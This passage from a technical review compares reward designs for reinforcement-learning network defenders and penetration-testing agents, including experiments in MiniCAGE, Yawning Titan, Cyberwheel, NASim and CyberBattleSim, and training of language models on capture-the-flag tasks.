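If the runs followed a normal distribution, DR′ would be about 1.35. The published values are all between 0.12 and 0.47. In MiniCAGE, where each value comes from a single set of 25 runs, this suggests that most runs ended close together and a few ended far away. (The Yawning Titan values are averages over 15 settings, and in some of those nearly all the runs may have been identical.)

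On this reading, differences in $\sigma$ are not evidence that sparse training is more or less reproducible. In MiniCAGE, $\sigma$ is 0.46 for the sparse positive reward and 0.31 for the default reward, while in Yawning Titan it is lower for the sparse rewards. The February 2026 version of the paper also states that dispersion across runs is two orders of magnitude higher for dense rewards, but in its results with decoys, the largest value is less than three times the smallest, and the sparse positive and dense negative rewards tie at 0.12.

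The confidence intervals for the ground truth score give a rough measure of reproducibility. If they reflect variation among the 25 MiniCAGE runs, the standard deviation for PPO agents was about 0.12 hosts with the sparse positive reward and 0.24 with the default reward. For DQN agents, it was about 0.16 and 0.13, respectively. Neither reward gave clearly more reproducible results across both algorithms.

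The best evidence for reproducibility is the number of runs that reached the optimum in Yawning Titan. At ten nodes, with decoys and the defender moving first, all 25 runs with the sparse positive reward reached it, compared with four for the dense negative reward and three for the complex one. When the attacker moved first, the counts were 25, seven and five. But when the defender moved first without decoys, only ten sparse positive runs reached the optimum, compared with 15 and 12 for the two dense rewards. The sparse reward therefore made training more reproducible only when a good defender could earn it regularly.

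### Bad episodes and bad runs

In Yawning Titan, the worst-case figures mostly follow the averages. When the attacker moves first, the best possible score of 0.9 reflects about 90 attacks in a 100-step episode, with a standard deviation of 3. The worst 5% of episodes have about 96 attacks, for a score of 0.96. Bates and colleagues report the same score for the sparse positive agents, so the only remaining risk in that setting was an unusually active attacker.

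In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the sparse positive reward lost slightly fewer hosts on average than agents trained on the default reward, but they lost more in their worst 5% of episodes, averaging 3.11 hosts compared with 2.02. The ranking was the same with DQN, at 2.97 and 2.32. This contradicts the general claim that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies, at least in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two gyms.

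Bates and colleagues attribute the difference to a higher chance that the attacker disrupts the operational server, which carries a large penalty. That penalty is part of the default reward but not the ground truth score, so it cannot directly raise the number of lost hosts. However, an attacker that reaches the server has usually taken other hosts on the way, so such episodes could explain both results. The researchers suggest that the agents may not have explored enough and that tuning the training settings might help.

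The worst-case figure captures bad episodes but is a poor measure of bad training runs, such as the two that averaged 17 compromised nodes. Chan and colleagues propose measuring these with the conditional value at risk of final performance across runs, but Bates and colleagues do not report it. Their 25 runs would be too few for a good estimate anyway, since the worst 5% is roughly one run.

### Positive and negative rewards

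The rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan consist entirely of penalties, so their sign might have caused the poor results. Bates and colleagues tested this on a ten-node network. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also added 10 to the dense negative reward, which gave the agent +1 for each clean node.

The table shows average ground truth scores, with the number of optimal runs out of 25 in brackets.

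| Reward | Red first, no decoys | Blue first, no decoys | Red first, decoys | Blue first, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 (25) | 3.91 (10) | 0.90 (25) | 0 (25) |
| Sparse positive minus 1 | 0.90 (25) | 2.61 (20) | 0.90 (25) | 0 (25) |
| Dense negative | 1.57 (12) | 1.76 (15) | 1.82 (7) | 1.48 (4) |
| Dense negative plus 10 | 1.49 (15) | 1.25 (17) | 1.64 (12) | 1.15 (15) |

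The sign of the reward was not the main cause. The sparse reward kept its advantage in three of the four settings when it consisted only of penalties, and the dense reward stayed well below the optimum when every reward was positive.

However, adding 10 to the dense reward raised the number of optimal runs from 4 to 15 in the setting with decoys where the defender moved first. The constant doesn't change the best policy here, so it must have affected how PPO learned.

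### A shared limit on updates

Bates and colleagues gave agents a reward of $1 - c$ when the network was clean and $-c$ otherwise, with five values of $c$ between −0.5 and 1.5. Setting $c$ to 0 gives the ordinary sparse positive reward. The choice of $c$ initially had a large effect on performance, which they traced to the way their software limits the size of each update.

PPO adjusts its two networks, the actor and the critic, by following a gradient. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction and relative size of the changes that would improve the result most quickly. An unusually large gradient can destabilize training, so many programs apply gradient clipping, which scales down all the numbers by the same factor when the gradient's overall size, or norm, exceeds a limit. Gradient clipping is separate from PPO's clipping of action probabilities.

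The PPO code in Stable-Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*), the library that Bates and colleagues used, adds the actor's loss to half the critic's squared error. It computes a single gradient for the sum and, by default, limits that gradient's norm to 0.5. Because the limit applies to the actor and critic together, a large critic error can shrink the actor's part of the gradient.

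When all the rewards grow, the actor's gradient stays about the same size because the program rescales the advantages in each small batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program does not rescale the returns that the critic is trained to predict, so the critic's errors and gradient grow with the rewards.

If the attacker holds the network permanently, the agent receives $-c$ on every step, and the value of that state is

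$$V = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor of 0.92 that Bates and colleagues used for this calculation, a shift of 1.5 gives a value of −18.75. The critic's predictions normally start near zero, so they have to change a lot to reach that value.

The researchers also measured $r$, the norm of the critic's gradient divided by the norm of the actor's, over the last fifth of training. If the two networks have separate weights and the limit is active, the norm left for the actor after clipping is

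$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to their measurements.

| Shift $c$ | Reward when clean / otherwise | Value of a lost network | Critic-to-actor ratio $r$ | Norm left for the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 6.25 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / −0.5 | −6.25 | 5.7 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −12.5 | 9.7 | 0.051 |
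| 1.5 | −0.5 / −1.5 | −18.75 | 14.4 | 0.035 |

The actor's share is more than three times as large with the ordinary sparse positive reward as with the reward shifted by 1.5. If the reported ratios exclude the factor of one half on the critic's error, the figures in the last column should be roughly twice as large, but their order stays the same.

Bates and colleagues then gave the two networks independent limits and adjusted some other settings. Without decoys and with a fixed order of moves, 249 of 250 runs across the five shifts reached the optimum. With the ordinary sparse positive reward, only 10 of 25 runs had reached it in one of these settings.

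This supports their explanation, but they changed the other settings at the same time, so the separate limits may not account for all of the improvement. The new version also did not help everywhere. With decoys and the random order of moves, the sparse positive reward's average score worsened from 0.99 to 2.69.

The earlier sign experiment also fits the explanation poorly. When there were no decoys and the defender moved first, the original PPO produced twice as many optimal runs with the reward shifted by 1 as with the ordinary reward, even though the shifted reward's critic-to-actor ratio is more than twice as high.

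One reason may be that Adam, the library's default optimizer, divides each number in the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If clipping shrinks the actor's gradient by the same factor in every batch, Adam largely cancels the reduction. The shared limit should therefore do the most harm when the critic's errors vary sharply from batch to batch, or when the actor's gradient is so small that the constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero is no longer negligible.

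### Whether the shared limit explains the dense rewards' failure

The shared limit may also explain part of the dense rewards' poor results, but no experiment has tested this. Under the dense negative reward, a permanently lost 50-node network has a value of −625 at a discount factor of 0.92, about 33 times as large as the most extreme value in the shift study. If the critic-to-actor ratio kept rising at the rate seen in that study, it would reach several hundred and leave the actor less than 0.002 out of the limit of 0.5. The main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the values even larger.

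This would fit the dense agents falling further behind as the networks grew. It would also explain why adding 10 to the dense reward helped only a little on the ten-node network. The addition brings the value of a lost network to zero but raises the value of a permanently clean one to 125, so the range of values that the critic has to learn shifts without narrowing.

Other results suggest that the shared limit is at most part of the cause. DQN has no separate actor for the critic's errors to interfere with, yet on 50-node networks with decoys, DQN agents trained with the dense negative reward averaged 11.14 compromised nodes, compared with 2.76 for those trained with the sparse positive reward. Large rewards could still have caused this, since DQN also has to predict large returns. But in the 2023 CAGE experiments, multiplying every penalty by ten barely changed the final scores.

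Bates and colleagues ran their modified PPO only on the sparse positive reward and its shifted versions. They report no dense results with separate limits or with normalised rewards, such as the share of clean nodes. If agents trained on a normalised dense reward matched the sparse ones, reward size would explain the dense agents' earlier failure. If they still fell behind under both versions of PPO, the case that density itself makes learning harder would be much stronger.

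## What trained defenders do, and what practitioners advise

### Where the attacker gets in

In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the sparse positive reward lost nearly as many machines on average as agents trained on the default CAGE 2 reward, but not the same ones. Bates and colleagues ran the trained agents against the B-line attacker for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. They counted how often the attacker disrupted the operational server, which the factory depends on, and how often it had full control of a machine in each part of the network. The table gives averages per episode.

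| Training reward | Disruptions of the operational server | Control of the operational server | Control of enterprise hosts | Control of user hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 20.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 | 22.16 |
| Default | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 | 4.20 |
| Sparse negative | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 | 1.07 |

The last three columns probably count how many times the attacker gained control of a machine, not how many steps it kept control. Agents trained on the sparse negative reward had the lowest total, about 15, but the worst ground truth score, 2.77 compromised hosts per step. That score seems to include the starting host, which the attacker always keeps. If so, the attacker held about 1.8 other hosts on average and kept each one for about 12 steps. The same calculation for the sparse positive and default agents gives little more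 than one step per machine, so those defenders usually restored a host almost as soon as they lost it.

The defenders' own actions show where each group made its stand. These figures are also averages per 100-step episode.

| Training reward | User hosts restored | Enterprise hosts restored | Operational server restored | All restorations | Removals | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 62.93 | 3.01 | 0.38 | 66.33 | 15.39 | 7.51 |
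| Sparse positive-negative | 62.86 | 5.18 | 7.15 | 75.18 | 10.63 | 7.15 |
| Default | 16.31 | 57.36 | 11.91 | 85.58 | 3.34 | 5.73 |
| Sparse negative | 6.67 | 4.76 | 17.17 | 28.60 | 14.29 | 15.58 |

The sparse positive agents restored user hosts on nearly two steps out of three, and the attacker rarely got any further. The default agents let the attacker reach the enterprise subnet, then restored enterprise hosts 57 times per episode. The sparse negative agents mostly let the attacker keep a foothold in the outer subnets and repeatedly removed it from the operational server.

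Agents trained on the sparse negative reward, which penalises only disruption of the operational server, allowed the most disruption. The default reward also penalises the losses that come before a disruption, and agents trained on it almost never let the attacker disrupt the server. This is evidence for intermediate penalties, at least when the owner most wants to avoid disruption.

The sparse positive-negative result is harder to explain. This reward adds a penalty for disruption to the sparse positive reward, yet disruption was nine times as frequent. A few bad training runs could produce an average like that, but Bates and colleagues don't report how these counts vary between runs.

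### Penalties that treat different losses alike

Bates and colleagues trace the default agents' behaviour to the sizes of the penalties. They list four ways in which the CAGE 2 reward treats different situations as equal:

- Every user host has the same penalty, although some are easier to attack than others. The same is true of the enterprise hosts.
- Losing the operational server has the same penalty as losing an enterprise host, 1 point per step, although an attacker on the operational server is one move from causing a 10-point disruption.
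- Losing an operational host has the same penalty as losing a user host, 0.1 per step, although the operational host is much closer to the server.
- Restoring any machine has a penalty of 1, as much as losing an enterprise host for one step or a user host for ten.

The first two matter less than they seem to, because the value function accounts for how dangerous a state is and the reward doesn't have to. If losing the operational server usually leads to a disruption a step later, a well-trained critic will give that state a low value whatever the immediate penalty.

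The third is a problem when the attacker changes. The critic must train against an attacker that uses operational hosts before it can learn that they are dangerous, and B-line takes a different route. A defender trained on B-line would therefore have neither experience nor a large penalty to guide it against an attacker that went through those hosts. The sparse positive reward avoids this problem because it stops as soon as the attacker leaves the user subnet.

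The fourth is a real trade-off. Suppose the attacker retakes a user host five steps after every restoration. Each restoration then loses 1 point and saves 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if it also delays the attacker's advance. Keeping an enterprise host safe for one extra step would be enough. But the agent loses the point immediately, while the benefit comes later as an intrusion that doesn't happen. An agent early in training may therefore learn not to restore user hosts. Bates and colleagues argue that this biases agents towards restoring only enterprise hosts and the operational server, which conflicts with the need to stop the attacker in the user subnet.

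The counts fit this account, but they also suggest that the default agents had not found the best policy for their own reward. Under the default reward, which deducts a point for each restoration, the sparse positive agents would lose about 66 points per episode to restorations. The default agents lost about 86 that way, out of a total loss of about 99. Stopping the attacker early therefore led to a smaller restoration penalty.

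The retrained competition winner from the 2023 study, which ran on a different version of the software, supports the same conclusion. It lost only about 16 points per episode under the same penalties, so it can't have restored machines more than about 16 times. Its fixed rule for choosing decoys may not explain much of the gap, because Emerson and colleagues say MiniCAGE automatically deploys the strongest decoy on each host. Restoring machines on 86 of 100 steps seems to result from poor training on the default reward, and only partly from that reward's penalties.

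No experiment has distinguished between the two explanations. A researcher could do so by changing only the penalty for restoring a machine, retraining the agents and checking whether they move their defence to the user subnet.

### Whether the sparse policies are better aligned

Bates and colleagues argue that the sparse positive agents defend the network as its owner would want. About 92% of the attacker's gains against these agents were on user hosts, which have the fewest privileges and matter least to operations. The default agents let the attacker into the enterprise subnet about 22 times per episode and onto the operational server about eight times. In a real network, each of those intrusions could expose data or let the attacker install something that survives the clean-up.

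The CAGE 2 network exists to run a factory, and the attacker's goal is to stop it. The default agents were best at preventing this, with about one disruption in 33 episodes, compared with about one in four for the sparse positive agents. That is a ninefold increase, though Bates and colleagues call it slight.

Which policy is better depends on how much the owner would give up to avoid a disruption. For each extra disruption, the sparse positive agents prevented about 82 enterprise intrusions and 31 takeovers of the operational server, but allowed about 66 more intrusions on user hosts. A company with confidential records on its enterprise servers might well accept that tradeoff, but the operator of a plant where a stoppage is dangerous probably would not.

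Bates and colleagues suggest that the extra disruptions may result from too little exploration, or from a strategy of sacrificing the enterprise hosts and keeping the attacker busy next to its target, which may be the safest way to protect the operational server. They consider that strategy untenable in a real network. But if it does protect the server best, the default agents were following the incentive created by their reward, which includes a 10-point penalty for disruption.

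Scores on the default reward don't clearly show which agents were better, because the sparse positive agents had a worse average but a better median than the default agents. A typical sparse positive agent did slightly better even though it had never trained on that reward, but a minority of very bad results pulled down the average.

The averages are also hard to reconcile with the counts. Under the default penalties, the sparse positive agents' restorations, lost machines and 0.28 disruptions add up to a loss of about 73 points per episode, but an average of −1.37 per step is a loss of 137 per episode. A rule in the developer guide may explain the gap: the 10-point penalty continues on every step until the defender restores the server, which the sparse positive agents rarely did. If each disruption lasted about 24 steps, the totals would match, and the factory would have been out of action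 for much longer than the count of 0.28 suggests. The paper doesn't report downtime, which is what a factory owner would most want to know.

The comparison also covers only the B-line attacker, which defenders can stop by guarding a narrow route. The Meander attacker spreads through whole subnets and would be harder to handle for a defender that relies on restoring user hosts one at a time.

### Restoring a machine on every step

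The sparse rewards do not penalize the defender's own actions, which in Yawning Titan allowed a policy that no network owner would accept. The table gives the average number of restorations and decoys per 100-step episode, across all network sizes, for agents that could use both.

| Training reward | Red first: restorations | Red first: decoys | Blue first: restorations | Blue first: decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
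| Sparse positive | 100 | 0 | 0.63 | 99.37 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 0 | 32.71 | 67.29 |
| Dense negative | 88.40 | 11.60 | 59.84 | 39.96 |
| Complex dense negative | 81.29 | 18.71 | 41.07 | 57.96 |
| Sparse negative | 67.61 | 32.03 | 42.96 | 38.07 |

When the attacker moved first, the agents with the best possible ground truth score restored a node on all 100 steps. The attacker does nothing on about 10 of those steps, so about 10 restorations were of nodes that had not been compromised. The sparse reward doesn't penalize these restorations, and the ground truth score doesn't count them.

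In these networks, the attacker must enter through a single node. A defender that restores each lost node immediately therefore rebuilds the same machine on every step, which leaves it unusable for ordinary work. This is nearly the same as disconnecting the machine, the trivial solution that Yawning Titan's designers introduced action penalties to prevent.

This also shows how easy the task is once an agent has learned which action to take. It can earn the full sparse positive reward by repeating one action, restoring a node if the attacker moves first or placing a decoy if the defender does. The success of sparse rewards here is therefore only weak evidence that they would work in tasks where the right action changes from step to step.

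Restoring a real machine can interrupt the people using it. In CAGE 2, as *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) notes, restoring a host disrupts its operation, and it is the only defensive action with a penalty. That penalty is the only part of the default reward that accounts for the network's users. It is crude, since it is the same for an idle laptop and a busy file server, but the sparse rewards don't account for users at all.

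Bates and colleagues say that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly even without a penalty. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored fewer machines than the default agents, 66 per episode compared with 86. But 63 of those 66 restorations were of user hosts, and the defender can win back only four of those hosts. On average, each of the four would be rebuilt about every six steps. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the agents with a penalty for restoring made fewer restorations than the sparse positive agents.

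Even with the complex dense reward, agents restored nodes less often because they had learned a worse defence, not because of the penalty for restoring. A penalty changes the best policy only if it outweighs the benefit of the action. This reward subtracts 0.5 for restoring a node and 1 for every step on which a node stays compromised, so restoring is still the better choice whenever a node has probably been compromised. The best policy would therefore restore nodes on at least 90 steps.

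A better test would measure lost service directly. It could include simulated employees and count how often they can reach the services they need, as in the multi-objective experiments on an enlarged CAGE 2 network. The designer could then see whether few machines were compromised because the agent defended well or because it kept everyone off the network.

### Faults in simulators

A trained agent's behaviour also reflects faults in the simulator. Emerson and colleagues found three kinds in CAGE 2. First, some actions did not work as documented. The software treated one type of decoy as another, and the defender could not remove a third type. Second, some intrusions did not appear in the defender's observations, which greatly lowered the detection rate on certain hosts. Third, only certain kinds of intrusion reliably led to a penalty.

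The missing penalties are the most serious fault for reward design. If the defender loses a point for restoring a host but nothing for leaving a certain kind of intrusion in place, it has an incentive to ignore that kind of intrusion. The trained defender would seem to overlook these intrusions for no reason, and nobody could find the cause by reading the documented reward function.

Faults can also distort comparisons between agents. For example, the CAGE 2 winner scored lower after the two bug fixes. One bug made an attack always fail on two of the five user hosts, and the other made the first observation falsely show that the attacker had already scanned every host. Bates and colleagues (2023) retrained the winner on both versions and reproduced the original scores on the old one, so the difference came from the software, not an unlucky training run.

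| Attacker and episode length | Competition version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| B-line, 30 steps | −3.47 | −4.23 |
| B-line, 50 steps | −6.41 | −7.60 |
| B-line, 100 steps | −13.76 | −15.99 |
| Meander, 30 steps | −5.64 | −5.62 |
| Meander, 50 steps | −8.69 | −8.89 |
| Meander, 100 steps | −16.60 | −17.00 |

Over 100 steps against B-line, the bug fixes lowered the score by 2.2 points. No reward change in the same study moved the score against B-line by that much. A reader comparing two papers that used different versions could easily mistake the effect of a bug fix for the effect of a reward.

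The lower score does not prove that the winner had exploited a fault. The repair gave the attacker a working route through two more hosts, which would also lower the score of a defence that exploited no fault. The old policy might also have relied on the false first observation. Bates and colleagues changed the route and the observation at the same time, so the cause of the drop can't be determined from their results.

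Simulators are also difficult to check, because training pushes an agent towards whatever scores well, including rare combinations of actions. Emerson and colleagues compared MiniCAGE with CAGE 2 using six pairs of scripted agents, over 500 episodes per pair, and found a correlation of 1.00 between the rewards. The defenders restored hosts, placed decoys or did nothing. These scripts never try the rare combinations that a trained agent might find, so the test shows only that the two simulators agree on simple behaviour.

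### Points for decoys in Cyberwheel

Cyberwheel, the simulator in which Mukherjee and colleagues tested rewards written by a language model, has a different problem: its defender can use only decoys and receives a large positive reward when the attacker hits one. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes Cyberwheel's score as a measure of the defender's success through decoys.

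The attacker has its own reward table. In the baseline version that Mukherjee and colleagues print, the attacker gets 10 points for moving to another machine and 50 for achieving its objective there, and decoys have no separate entry. If the simulator applies that table as printed, the attacker and the defender both gain when the attacker hits a decoy.

The attacker's points do no harm while it follows a script, because they don't affect what it does. If both sides learned from these rewards, though, they would no longer be opponents, because the attacker could collect points by attacking decoys and the defender would score highly for providing them. Neither would learn much about protecting real machines. Even with a scripted attacker, a defender earns more from an intruder that keeps hitting decoys than from one that never gets in.

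Another fault in the first table that the language model wrote for Cyberwheel is that a defender can gain points by repeatedly placing and removing a decoy, whether or not there is an attacker. Placing a decoy earns 20 points, plus 2 on each later step until it is removed, and removing it loses 10, so each cycle gains at least 10 points. The baseline table subtracts points for both actions, so it has no such loop.

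Doing nothing also has a lasting effect. The table subtracts 5 points at once and 1 on every later step, so a single idle move at the start of a 100-step episode loses about 104 points, while the same move at the end loses 5. A designer can find both faults before training with simple arithmetic, by adding up the rewards for any sequence of actions that returns the network to its earlier state and comparing the penalty for one action early and late in the episode.

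### The practitioner workshop

Much of what designers know about such problems is never published. In November 2025, Hicks and colleagues ran an online workshop to collect this knowledge from 25 specialists in academia, industry and government. The three sessions covered the limitations of current simulators, design and testing, and best practice and open problems. In each session, participants first answered questions independently on a shared virtual whiteboard, then discussed their answers as a group. The organisers later sorted the whiteboard contents and their own notes by theme. Participants could also add material directly to the resulting paper. The discussion was held under Chatham House rules, so the paper doesn't attribute comments to individuals.

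The paper advises designers to justify the reward by reference to the purpose of the defence, and to write the justification down. They should check whether the reward accidentally gives different situations the same value, such as restoring a user host and restoring an operational server. They should also keep the reward simple, ideally sparse, with a few goal states that the agent can realistically reach. The paper adds that this is feasible when episodes begin with a clean network, and that sparse rewards have to be balanced against exploration and stability. It suggests training on small networks first and moving to larger ones.

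Other design choices also affect what a defender learns from its reward. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. They advise designers to model how long actions take, since rebuilding a machine and scanning it take different amounts of time. They also caution against fixed-length episodes, because nothing that happens after the last step affects the agent's reward, and a real intruder may wait months before acting.

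Hicks and colleagues recommend examining which hosts the attacker reached, how often, and where the defender acted, as well as the total reward. The MiniCAGE counts are an example, and they showed a difference that was barely visible in the ground truth score. Hicks and colleagues also recommend several independent training runs with confidence intervals.

The workshop is useful evidence of which problems experienced designers run into, but weaker evidence that a particular remedy works. The paper doesn't report how many participants supported each piece of advice on rewards, whether any disagreed, or how the organisers chose the participants. Participants wrote their answers independently, which reduces the risk that the first speaker sets the direction of a discussion, but the paper reports only the themes the organisers drew from those answers.

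The advice in favour of sparse rewards is not independent of the experiments either. Hicks and Bates co-wrote both the workshop paper and the 2026 study. Nine of the workshop paper's fifteen authors and all three of the study's authors work at the Alan Turing Institute. The workshop paper also cites the group's experiments to support the advice. Agreement between the two papers therefore adds little to the experimental results.

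Hicks and colleagues also believe that the main obstacle in this field is formulating the task, not the learning algorithms. The reward experiments give some reason to doubt this, because changing PPO's update limits and settings was enough to make the sparse positive reward work in one case where most runs had failed to reach the optimum.

### Four recommendations and their evidence

The 2026 study ends with four recommendations of its own. They overlap with the workshop's advice, but each comes with some measurements.

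| Recommendation | What the experiments measured | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default | Two sparse rewards usually beat two dense ones in Yawning Titan, with a small advantage in MiniCAGE | Whether this holds for tuned or rescaled dense rewards, or when the network starts compromised |
| Evaluate agents with a ground truth score | Total reward and compromised machines can give different rankings | Whether a simple count of machines is the right measure |
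| Randomise the order of moves | The order changes scores a great deal | Whether alternating turns with a random start resembles a real attack |
| Report risk and variation between runs | Agents with similar averages can have very different worst cases | Which statistics to report |

The warning against rewards that depend only on a bad outcome has the best support, because the sparse negative reward gave the worst average in both gyms and with both learning algorithms.

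The general preference for sparse rewards is less well supported. The evidence comes mostly from line-shaped networks where an agent can succeed by repeating one action, and from comparisons with dense rewards whose size grows with the network. The preference also depends heavily on the reward being aligned with the goal. Hicks and colleagues describe the usual goal of network defence as keeping a system running for its users while its hosts remain uncompromised. The sparse positive reward covers only whether hosts are uncompromised, so by their own description it is not fully aligned. Its agents constantly restore hosts, as one would expect when the reward does not depend on whether the system keeps running for its users.

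The logical case for a ground truth score is strong, since nobody can compare agents fairly on a reward that only some of them trained on. Bates and colleagues also say that rankings in earlier studies are likely to change and that researchers should re-evaluate published results where they can, but they did not re-score any earlier competition entries to check. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive and default agents do swap places, but this may reflect the default reward's extra weight on the operational server and have little to do with machines that the attacker took and lost within a step.

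Randomising the order of moves is a sensible precaution. The defender's scores fell under the random order, which shows how much a fixed order can inflate them. The workshop paper recommends avoiding turns altogether where possible. If a simulator has to keep them, the paper advises testing how sensitive the trained policy is to their order, which the 2026 study did not do.

To measure variation between runs, the study's recommendation refers to the ordinary interquartile range, which is better than the flawed normalised version, the only one given in its published tables. A designer who follows the recommendation should calculate the range from the ground truth score and also report how many runs failed.

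## Training studies of agents that must reach a distant goal

An attacker and a language model solving a security puzzle both start far from their goals and must make many correct choices to reach them, unlike a defender that begins with a clean network. An untrained agent that is rewarded only for reaching the goal may never receive a reward. Researchers have worked on this problem in penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises a simulated attack on its own systems to find weaknesses.

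### Rewards in attack simulators

The Network Attack Simulator (NASim), which grew out of *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), rewards the red agent for each machine it takes and subtracts a cost for each action. *GAIL-PT* (2022) writes the total as

$$R = \sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{value}(c) - \sum_{m \in M} \mathrm{cost}(m)$$

where $C$ is the set of machines taken and $M$ the set of actions. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) keeps the values of the original benchmark. A sensitive machine is worth 100 points and any other machine 5. A scan costs 1 point, and an attempt to break into a machine or to gain fuller control of it costs 3.

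Suppose an agent takes over two sensitive machines and one ordinary one, using ten scans and six attacks. It earns 205 points for the machines and loses 28 for the scans and attacks, for a total of 177. An agent that only scans until the original limit of 1,000 steps and takes over no machines ends with −1,000.

This reward is dense, but it gives an untrained agent little guidance. Before its first success, the agent receives only penalties. Scans carry the smallest penalty, so the agent has an incentive to keep scanning, which never takes a machine by itself. The 5 points for an ordinary machine don't help much either. If a machine takes one attack to enter and another to control, the agent loses 6 points and earns 5, so the machine is worth taking only on the way to a sensitive one. This keeps a trained agent from collecting unimportant machines, but it weakens the signal early in training.

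A later version, *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), adds a bonus for each machine that a scan newly reveals. The agent receives this bonus only once per machine, whereas a defender could repeatedly collect a bonus for cleaning the same node.

Simon and colleagues also divide every reward by roughly the largest total available on the current network. They generate networks at random, and without this step a network with eight sensitive machines would offer about four times the reward of a network with two. Such differences can destabilise value estimates. Bates and colleagues did not scale the dense rewards in their Yawning Titan experiments this way.

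CyberBattleSim, a simulator from Microsoft, also rewards progress. In *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), the reward is the value of each node the attacker takes, so a database server is worth more than a test machine. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) adds that the simulator calculates the reward after every step from the type of action, its result and the node's value. An extension called C-CyberBattleSim, documented in *Threat Models and Reward Function*, uses a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties. It also lets the designer choose the attacker's goal, such as controlling, disrupting or exploring the network.

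In a small example network from Microsoft, the best sequence takes about 20 actions. A person needs about 50 on a first attempt, and one run by an agent acting at random lasted about 500 steps, many of them failed actions.

The red agent in the CAGE simulator has a reward scheme closer to a single reward at the goal. According to *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022), the agent receives a large final reward for compromising the target and no penalty for its actions, because the discount factor already favours speed. The discount factor encourages an agent that already reaches the target to do so faster, but it doesn't help an agent find the target for the first time.

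### Reward machines

Li, Dai and Yan (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, broke the task into stages using a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages with rules for moving between them. A detector identifies events such as a successful connection to a new machine. When the right event occurs, the reward machine moves to its next stage and can issue a reward. It can also move back, for example when the agent has used up everything it found at an earlier stage.

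Li and colleagues built two reward machines, one with three stages and one with four. The extra stage was the discovery of new hosts on the network. Both reward machines gave the agent 1 point each time it gained full control of a host and 10 points for reaching the final goal. The agent used a variant of DQN with a separate neural network for each stage, so what it learned about one stage did not overwrite what it had learned about another. For comparison, they trained ordinary DQN agents, with a single neural network for the whole task, on the same rewards.

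The table gives steps per episode in two CyberBattleSim networks, as means for the chain-shaped network and medians for the more complex mesh. Each agent trained for 100 episodes, and the evaluation covered 50.

| Agent | Chain, during training | Chain, after training | Mesh, during training | Mesh, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, separate networks | 186 | 23 | 225 | 206 |
| Three stages, one network | 375 | 30 | 310 | 336 |
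| Four stages, separate networks | 104 | 21 | 235 | 211 |
| Four stages, one network | 218 | 767 | 276 | 305 |

During training, the agents with separate networks needed about half as many steps on the chain and 15% to 27% fewer on the mesh.

The comparison doesn't show whether rewards for completed stages speed up learning, because every agent received them. The gain must come from splitting the policy or from the memory this provides. A reward machine always tells the agent which stage it has reached, while a plain DQN agent has to infer this from its latest observation.

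Even the gain from splitting the policy is uncertain. Li and colleagues state that all four agents receive the same reward for the same behaviour. If so, the two agents with a single network are identical, whatever their number of stages. Yet on the chain, one averaged 375 steps during training and the other 218, and after training they averaged 30 and 767. Between identical agents, such differences must be due to chance, and they are about as large as the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Li and colleagues appear to have trained each agent only once. Training each several times would show how much of the halving is due to splitting the policy.

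To isolate the effect of staged rewards, a researcher would have to train the same algorithm twice, once with 10 points for the goal alone and once with the extra point for each machine, and compare how often and how fast each trained agent reaches the goal.

### Learning from a group of attempts

With language models, agents no longer begin with random actions, because a model trained on a lot of text about computers can already solve some security tasks. In a typical set-up, the model writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated test system) runs it, and the model receives the output before writing the next command. The tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to recover a secret string called the flag. A program can check the string, which gives a verifiable outcome reward.

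Many of these studies train the model with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It is a relative of PPO that does without a critic. Instead, it has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the standard of comparison. For attempt $i$ in a group of $n$, with rewards $R_1$ to $R_n$, the usual form of the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}$$

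The algorithm makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has one of −0.38. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a multi-step version in which everything the model wrote during an attempt shares the same advantage. A pointless command in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the command that solved the task, and the algorithm needs many attempts to distinguish the two.

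If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - p^n$$

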